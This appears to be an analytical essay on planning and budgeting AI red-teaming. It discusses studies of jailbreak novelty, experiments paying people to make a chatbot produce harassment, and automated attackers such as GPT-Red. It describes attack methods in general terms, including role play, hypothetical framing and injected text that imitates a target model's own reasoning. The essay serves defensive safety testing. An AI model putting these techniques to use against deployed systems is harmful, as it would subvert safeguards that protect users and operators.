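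None of this would appear in a count of tactics. Testers labeled each of the 537 successful jailbreaks with one "dominant" tactic from a list of seven, even if it combined several, so the totals would not show a new combination of familiar tactics.

### Old parts in new combinations

Dabas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Déjà Vu* that new jailbreaks largely recombine techniques from earlier ones. They used an automated pipeline to extract about 17,000 techniques from 32 papers on attacks, published over about two years, and compress them into about 400 building blocks. Language models wrote a readable description of each block.

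The compression relies on dictionary learning, which represents each item as a list of numbers, then searches for a much smaller dictionary of lists, or blocks. Adding together a few blocks in different amounts approximately rebuilds each item. If 400 blocks can rebuild 17,000 techniques, most of the techniques overlap heavily. To test whether later attacks were new, Dabas and colleagues tried to rebuild them using only blocks taken from earlier ones. A few blocks were usually enough to explain a later attack well, and the explanations improved as the dictionary covered more earlier techniques.

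That improvement is weaker support than it seems. A larger dictionary contains all the blocks of a smaller one plus extra ones, so the best fit can't get worse. The fit would improve even if every later attack contained something new. We would learn more from knowing whether the improvement levels off and how much of each later attack the blocks can't rebuild.

Even if the finding is right and nobody ever invents another building block, the existing 400 can be combined into 79,800 pairs (400 × 399/2) and about 10.6 million triples. A team that tested 100 triples a day would need about 290 years to get through them. By this count, attackers could keep producing new attacks for a very long time without any new building blocks.

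Most of those combinations may be useless, however. Some blocks would contradict each other, and others would add nothing to a trick that already works alone. The number that matters is how many combinations succeed:

| Share of triples that work | Working triples | Average wait at 100 random tries a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 106,000 | 1 day |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1,060 | 100 days |
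| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 11 | 27 years |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, and the answer would change with every new model. People also don't choose parts at random. A good tester guesses which ones might fit together, and much of what we call creativity may consist of guessing well. An attack that recombines known parts can still be hard to think of. The attack on HAWK extended well-known tools, yet expert reviewers had missed it for two years.

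The dictionary may also miss what is new in an attack. Its blocks have to be fairly general to cover 17,000 techniques, and almost any attack on a chatbot involves some form of disguise, pressure or pretence. A language model will probably describe a strange new trick in familiar terms, so the trick looks familiar before the comparison begins. A simple sum of blocks also doesn't record the order of the steps, which can matter. The analyst may mistake whatever the blocks can't rebuild for noise, although any new idea would be in that remainder.

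An analyst could test the method by removing every paper that uses a well-known type of attack, such as spreading a request over several turns, and checking whether the remaining blocks can account for it. If they easily can, the method can't detect a new idea. The analyst could also try to rebuild the earlier attacks from the later ones. An equally good fit in both directions would show that the papers share a vocabulary, but not that later attackers had built on earlier work.

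Published papers also differ from a campaign log. Researchers read one another's work, write up what succeeded and need a contribution that looks new, and many of their attacks are automated. Their 400 blocks can't show when a particular team will start repeating itself. A team could find out by labelling the attacks in its own log twice, once by single tactic and once by combination of tactics. If new tactics stop appearing while new combinations keep succeeding, the testers still have ideas, but a log with only one label per attack wouldn't show them.

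## Dividing a testing budget between longer sessions, new testers and machines

An organiser whose log shows who tried what, when and at what cost can work out where the next dollar of testing would buy the most. The rule is to spend it on the option with the highest expected value of new finds per dollar. If every new strategy is worth the same, the best option is the one with the lowest

cost per new strategy = cost per successful attack ÷ share of successful attacks that are new.

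An attack is new here if its strategy was missing from the shared record when the tester logged it. In this invented example, an organiser compares an experienced team with a group of newcomers:

| | Experienced team | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Recent successful attacks | 100 | 100 |
| Cost of each | $50 | $120 |
| Attacks that were new | 3 | 10 |
| Cost per new strategy | $1,667 | $1,200 |

The newcomers cost more than twice as much per successful attack, but they are the better buy unless fewer than about 7 in 100 of their successes are new. At $120 per success, a rate of 7.2% works out to $1,667 per new attack.

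The counts should cover only recent attacks, because an average over the whole campaign would include the easy first-week finds, which nobody can make again. The share of recent finds that were new serves the same purpose as the Good–Turing estimate but uses the order of the finds.

Samples this small can easily mislead. The 95% interval for 3 in 100 runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%, so the experienced team's true cost per new strategy could be anywhere from $590 to $8,000, while the newcomers' could be anywhere from $680 to $2,450. If the experienced team had found five new strategies instead of three, its cost would have been $1,000 per strategy, making it the cheaper team. Spending the budget in batches and recalculating after each one is therefore safer than committing all of it to the winner of one comparison.

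The table also leaves out the cost of finding and briefing the newcomers. If that came to $6,000, their first ten strategies would cost $1,800 each, more than the experienced team's strategies. If the newcomers kept finding strategies at the same rate for 300 attacks, the cost would fall to $1,400 each, but the rate would probably drop before then.

### How the choice can reverse

Suppose the organiser gives a serious new strategy five points and a minor one a single point. Two of the experienced team's three finds are serious, compared with one of the newcomers' ten. The experienced team scores 11 points and the newcomers score 14, but the newcomers cost more than twice as much.

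A looser standard for what counts as a repeat can have the same effect. Seven of the newcomers' ten finds might be known tricks in a new language, like many of the prompts in Adversarial Nibbler's second round. If an analyst counts those as repeats, the newcomers have three new strategies. If the experienced team loses only one find under the same rule, it again costs less per new strategy.

| Way of counting | Experienced team | Newcomers |
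|---|---|---|
| Every new strategy equally | $1,667 each | $1,200 each |
| By severity | $455 per point | $857 per point |
| Looser sameness threshold | $2,500 each | $4,000 each |

No single way of counting is correct. An organiser who wants to protect speakers of many languages may have good reason to count each translation separately. But the organiser should choose the weights and the threshold before seeing the results, because it is easy to find a rule afterwards that favours a popular team.

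The rule also gives a stopping point. If the cheapest option costs $5,000 per new strategy and the owner would pay only $3,000 for one, more testing isn't worth buying. Stopping there doesn't mean the system is safe, because a strategy that accounts for one in 1,000 of a team's successes has about a 90% chance of not appearing in the next 100 successes, and a real attacker with other habits might try it first. Feffer and colleagues add that finding little in an area is evidence about the testers' instructions as well as about the model.

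### Longer sessions or new people

Extending a session is often the cheapest option, since the tester already knows the target. Testers are poor judges of when they have run out of ideas, because people tend to underestimate how creative their later ideas will be (the "creative cliff illusion"). The organiser should instead decide whether to continue by looking at what the tester found in the last hour. Recent finds should also guide when to end a whole campaign, since reports to bug bounties fall off slowly.

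How long each tester should stay depends on the cost of replacing them. Suppose every tester finds four new strategies in the first hour, two in the second, one in the third and, on average, half of one in the fourth. The table includes the paid briefing in each tester's time.

| Hours of testing per person | New strategies per person | Per paid hour, with a half-hour briefing | Per paid hour, with a five-hour briefing |
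|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 6 | 2.40 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 7 | 2.00 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 1.67 | 0.83 |

The organiser does best by changing testers every hour when the briefing is short and keeping each one for three hours when it is long. A public chatbot that anyone can attack after reading a page of instructions is close to the short-briefing case, and a bank's internal software is closer to the long-briefing one.

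The calculation assumes that each new tester brings fresh ideas. If replacements have the same training as the people they replace, their first hour will partly repeat work already recorded, and it may be better to keep the testers who know the system. Someone with a different background may cost more to recruit and brief but is more likely to start with a high rate of new findings. Organisers rarely know in advance who will do so, so a small paid trial with several kinds of people is more useful than a long contract with one kind.

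Moving testers to an untested product lets them reuse familiar strategies, as bug bounty hunters do. This is probably the best use of the money if the owner wants a list of flaws to fix, but most of the findings won't help if the aim is to learn new strategies.

### Rewriting the brief

Rewriting the testers' instructions costs almost nothing compared with bringing in new testers. If a rewrite costs $600 in staff time and raises the experienced team's rate from three new strategies per 100 attacks to four, the next 300 attacks will yield three extra strategies at $200 each.

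Nobody has measured whether a rewrite would do that for people, but Feffer and colleagues' simulated attackers were sensitive to their instructions. Changing the kind of harm named in the brief typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the model under attack. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. The success rate was lower when the instructions defined the harm, at 15.1% compared with 18.7% without a definition. Both comparisons are weak because the examples and definitions came with five existing briefs that also differed in other ways.

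Giving testers examples may also raise their success but reduce variety, since they can copy the examples. An organiser could include examples in the brief for only half the testers, then compare how many new strategies each group produces.

The effect of a brief's specificity also varied by type of harm. For harms to people's autonomy, the success rate fell from 19.2% to 15.3% as the brief became more specific. For psychological harm, it was 20.7% with the broadest brief, lower with intermediate ones, and 22.7% with the most specific. Rotating several briefs is therefore better than looking for one ideal level of detail.

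### Sharing the record

If seeing the record had helped the newcomers avoid repeats and find three more new strategies in their 100 attacks, each new strategy would have cost $923 instead of $1,200. The organiser could discourage copying by sharing the names of known strategies but not the working prompts.

The record also changes the value of every option, so the organiser should compare options by what each would add to the rest of the plan. For example, if half of the newcomers' ten strategies would have turned up anyway in next week's automated run, which the owner has already paid for, the newcomers add only five strategies, at $2,400 each.

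### Paying people to be different

A more direct approach is to pay testers for novelty. The draft paper *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, 2025) describes two experiments that did this, one in April 2025 with 521 people and one in July with 554. A later version is a chapter of Walter's dissertation, *Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems* (2026).

Recruits from an online panel held three conversations with a small, weakly protected language model and tried to make it produce harassing text. Software scored each of the model's replies from 0 to 1 for harassment. It also scored novelty by measuring the distance between the reply's embedding and the closest earlier reply in the same experimental group, leaving out the current conversation. People in the control group saw only the harassment score, and for each conversation they earned

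fixed bonus × harassment.

The others saw both scores and earned

fixed bonus × harassment × novelty.

In April, the novelty score in this formula ranged from 0 to 1, so people paid for novelty could never earn more than the control group for equally harassing text. In July, it ranged from 1 to 2, so they would earn at least as much as the control group. If lower pay had caused a poor result in April, the result should have improved in July.

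The researchers judged success by novelty-weighted harassment, which is harassment multiplied by novelty on the 0-to-1 scale. They averaged the highest reply score from each of a person's three conversations.

| Average score | April, control | April, paid for novelty | July, control | July, paid for novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.222 | 0.160 | 0.241 | 0.187 |
| Novelty | 0.370 | 0.374 | 0.354 | 0.358 |
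| Novelty-weighted harassment | 0.092 | 0.072 | 0.097 | 0.079 |

In both experiments, paying for novelty barely changed novelty but reduced harassment by more than a fifth. As a result, the combined score was about 20% lower than in the control groups (p = 0.025 in April and 0.037 in July).

Those p-values come from one-sided tests in the opposite direction to the researchers' prediction. Walter also calls the two-sided results significant, but their p-values are 0.050 and 0.074, so the evidence that the scheme made the combined score worse is only moderate. The evidence that harassment fell is stronger, with two-sided p-values of 0.005 and 0.016. Neither experiment shows any sign of the improvement the scheme was meant to bring.

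People wrote slightly but significantly more varied messages when they earned money for novelty, but the model's replies were not consistently more varied. Rehse and colleagues also found that messages written with and without the bonus were in different regions of the embedding space, and they suggest that people share beliefs about what counts as novel. If everyone who wants to be original turns to the same unusual topic, a novelty bonus can change what people write about without making their messages more varied overall.

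### Why the payment may have backfired

The researchers attribute this to people struggling to pursue two goals at once. Many already found it difficult to get the model to harass anyone, and having to do it in a new way made it harder.

Lower effort is a less likely cause. In April, people paid for novelty sent 8.5 messages per conversation, compared with 9.3 in the control group. In July, the two groups sent almost the same number, but harassment was still lower in the novelty group. The July formula also paid that group about a third more than the control group for the same amount of harassment, so low pay can't explain the drop in July.

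However, the July experiment changed the incentive for novelty as well as improving the pay. Raising novelty from 0.3 to 0.4 increased the April bonus by a third. In July the same improvement raised the multiplier from 1.3 to 1.4, an increase of less than 8%. People therefore had much less reason to pursue novelty in July, yet the result was similar. Merely seeing a second score may have been distracting. The experiments can't separate the effect of seeing the score from the effect of being paid for novelty, because everyone paid for novelty also saw the score. A third group that saw the score but earned money only for harassment would have helped.

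Rehse and colleagues report that the scheme did better on one measure in April, producing more novelty-weighted harassment per euro of bonus. That ratio is a poor guide to the cost of testing, because an organiser could improve it just as easily by cutting everyone's bonus. Judging by the averages above, the April bonuses for novelty were at most a third of the control group's, because the formula multiplied them by a number well below 1. In July, when the formula gave larger bonuses, the advantage reversed.

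Walter recommends rewarding novelty only in replies that reach a minimum level of harm. Among replies that passed such a minimum, those from people paid for novelty were more novel than the control group's at most of the levels tested. This is encouraging, but it does not test the recommendation, because nobody in the experiments was paid under a scheme with a minimum. Fewer replies from the novelty group scored highly for harassment, so those that passed may have come from a more skilled selection of people than those from the control group.

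The novelty score also rewarded new topics in the model's replies, which a tester could produce with an old trick. Most participants worked for about half an hour, on a model far behind the best of 2025. The study is good evidence against paying a casual crowd by this formula, but weak evidence about paying professionals for strategies that a person has checked are new.

### Better ways to reward new ideas

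*Incentivizing Creativity* (2016) reports a large laboratory experiment in which tournaments, where participants competed for pay, substantially increased creative output, while an unconditional wage gift had no effect. But a tournament rewards whatever the judges count, and they may not count new strategies.

Rewarding the search for new attacks separately from the work of making them reliable may be better than combining the two goals. In *Tuning the Diversity of Open-Ended Responses From the Crowd* (Lasecki, Homan and Bigham, 2014), people labelling images earned separate payments for proposing an answer, voting for an existing one or abstaining. By changing the payments, the researchers could control how much the crowd looked for new answers or settled on known ones. Labelling an image is much easier than attacking a model, but a red team could similarly pay some testers for a promising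 new approach, even if it only partly works, and pay others to turn it into a reliable attack. Rehse and colleagues likewise suggest that people first explore new areas and then look for harmful outputs within them.

They also point out that a single novelty score measures how unusual one reply was but doesn't show what nobody has tried. A list of gaps would be more useful, because an entry such as "We have 40 attacks through email and none through calendar invitations" gives a tester somewhere to start.

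Another flaw of a distance-based bonus is that it shrinks as the record grows. A reply that would have been far from all others on the first day is likely to be close to an earlier one by the last, so people who join late earn less for equally good work. The falling scores could also make the organiser think that the testers are running out of ideas. A fixed payment for each strategy that a reviewer accepts as new would avoid this decline, although new strategies would still become harder to find.

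Choosing testers carefully would also help. In both experiments, people who performed above the median produced nearly all the novelty-weighted harassment. The researchers split people by these same results, so the upper half was bound to score higher, but the size of the gap suggests that many participants contributed almost nothing. Walter also found that people relied too much on writing insults and hateful language themselves, which worked less well than indirect approaches such as role play. Training may therefore improve a weak group more cheaply than another bonus would.

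### Machines repeat themselves too

Training can make automated attackers repetitive, even though they don't get tired or bored. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* reports three runs in which one language model learned to attack another. The attacker earned a reward only for successful attacks, and the defender learned from them. After 24 rounds of attacker training, the average distance between attacks on the same forbidden behaviour fell to about 62% of its starting level. Meanwhile, the share of behaviours on which the attacker's first attempt worked rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%.

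The attacks had also become longer, which tends to bring embeddings closer together. Among attacks matched for length, variety was still down to about 70%. Software labeled 14% of early successes and 63% of late ones as requests framed as hypothetical or fictional.

In two of the runs, variety rose 41% and 66% above its starting level before it fell. A team that checked its automated attacker only in the first few rounds could conclude that training increases variety.

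A likely suspect is the defender, since an attacker might narrow its approach as the defender blocks everything else. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tested this by keeping one defender unchanged:

| Version | Variety after 12 rounds | Variety after 24 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Defender also learns | 89% | 55% |
| Defender never changes | 50% | 52% |
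| Attacker learns at half speed | 100% | 71% |

Variety fell fastest against the defender that never changed. By the end, the two attackers that learned at full speed had lost almost the same amount of variety. The exact timing is uncertain because each version was run only once, and two of them had already diverged before their settings differed. But variety can clearly fall even when the defender doesn't adapt.

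Tava attributes the repetition of similar attacks to the reward. Attacks that resembled earlier successes were 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to work than the rest, so an attacker that earns money, or in this case reward, only for success has an incentive to keep producing similar ones.

Suppose an attacker starts by using two tricks equally often, one that works 60% of the time and one that works 50%. After each round, the attacker adjusts each trick's share of attempts in proportion to its successes, so the ratio between them grows by a factor of 1.2. The better trick makes up 86% of attempts after ten rounds and more than 97% after 20. The other trick still works half the time but rarely appears in the log. In Tava's runs at full learning speed, between 80% and 92% of late attacks began with the same four words, although attacks with other openings still succeeded about half the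 time.

Tava didn't test whether variety would survive under a different reward, so the explanation is unproven. But the model's behavior resembles what happened at Dell, where contributors whose ideas had succeeded went on to propose similar ones. The same reward scheme could have a similar effect on people and the model even if they learn differently.

Developers can add a reward for novelty. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) trains an attacker on a sum of several terms, including bonuses for text that differs from earlier attempts. Each repetition reduces the bonus, which pushes the attacker to try something different. Because the terms are added instead of multiplied, a new attack can receive some reward even if it fails. The formula in Rehse and colleagues' April experiment gave failed attacks no reward for novelty.

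But *DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that novelty stagnates when methods reward distance from a long history of earlier attacks. Its method relaxed the demand for maximum success and changed the novelty reward, and it produced more varied attacks than earlier methods at several levels of success. An organiser who buys an automated red-teaming service should therefore ask what it rewards and check how the variety of its attacks changed over a long run.

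### GPT-Red against human attackers

The strongest published case for machines comes from OpenAI. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to carry out prompt injection attacks. Training it took about as much computing power as one of the company's large post-training runs. The model practised against several defending models at once, and it could try out drafts of an attack on its target and revise them before submitting one.

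The researchers compared GPT-Red with people on scenarios from the 2025 Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, with GPT-5.1 as the target. They removed each human attack and had a model write a replacement. GPT-5.5, an ordinary model, did about as well as the people with a single try and no access to the target. It did better when it could test its drafts, and GPT-Red did best, although it had not trained on these scenarios.

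This is strong evidence that a trained machine can beat a large crowd at making an attack work in a given scenario. The effort was unequal because GPT-Red had vast training, including practice against OpenAI's own earlier models, but that matters little to an organiser who can use the finished attacker. The more important limitation is that the comparison measured success and not novelty. Wallace and colleagues say in a footnote that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses.

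GPT-Red's usual training exercise specified in advance what the attacker could change, such as one search result or a few files, and what harm it should cause. A person can look for other ways into the system that the exercise left out. GPT-Red also had less practice with images, attacks spread over several turns and requests for forbidden content.

Within its limits, GPT-Red did come up with new strategies. Late in training, it began to write text that imitated the target's reasoning, so that the target treated the attacker's instructions as its own thoughts. Wallace and colleagues considered this strategy new when they found it, although another research group discovered it at about the same time. People had therefore not exhausted the good strategies before GPT-Red was developed.

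Wallace and colleagues also found that an attacker trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training it against many defenders with different strengths pushed it towards attacks aimed at each one's weakness. In a test with nine defenders, attacks that beat one did not always work on the others. This fits with Tava's results, because a single defender that keeps learning may still reward one dominant trick, whereas there may be no single trick that works on nine different defenders. Rotating human testers among several systems is also worth trying, since they would be less likely to succeed by repeating a favourite attack.

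However, their evidence for GPT-Red's variety is mostly their own reading of its attacks. They don't report a count of strategies over time or an estimate of how many remain unseen.

### Who should do what

Automated attacks are cheap, so checking them can make up most of the cost of finding a new strategy. Suppose that 10,000 successful automated attacks cost $1,000. Software flags 200 as possibly new, and a person checks each one at a cost of $10, which brings the total to $3,000. If five are new, each costs $600, half as much as the newcomers' finds in the first example. If only one is new, it costs $3,000, more than a newcomer's find. Running ten times as many attacks would help only if some used new strategies, and a trained attacker may mostly repeat the ones it already uses well.

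The evidence supports using machines for work that can run to thousands of attempts within a known scenario, such as rewording attacks, combining known strategies and replaying old attacks after every update. Trying the fortieth version of an email is a poor use of a creative tester's time, and a machine will probably do it better.

People should spend more of their time on what the automated run leaves out, such as looking for new routes into the system, recognising harms that nobody listed, and questioning what the exercise allows an attacker to do. When someone finds a promising approach, a machine can try hundreds of variations on it the same day. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-Red followed high-level guidance and examples well, so a person may need to supply only the idea. The record should credit the result to both, or the machine will appear to have invented ideas that people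 gave it.

Old human attacks have limited value in this arrangement. Wallace and colleagues used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, then replayed the contest's human attacks on it. None worked, though the grader wrongly marked one as a success. GPT-Red still succeeded in just under 4% of its attempts at the same scenarios. The replay shows that GPT-5.6 can resist attacks people wrote for earlier systems, but those people never had a chance to respond to the new model. To find out what they could still add, the organiser would have to invite some of them back and give them the same access to the target as the machine. It would then be useful to count the strategies each side found that the other missed, and to record what each one cost.
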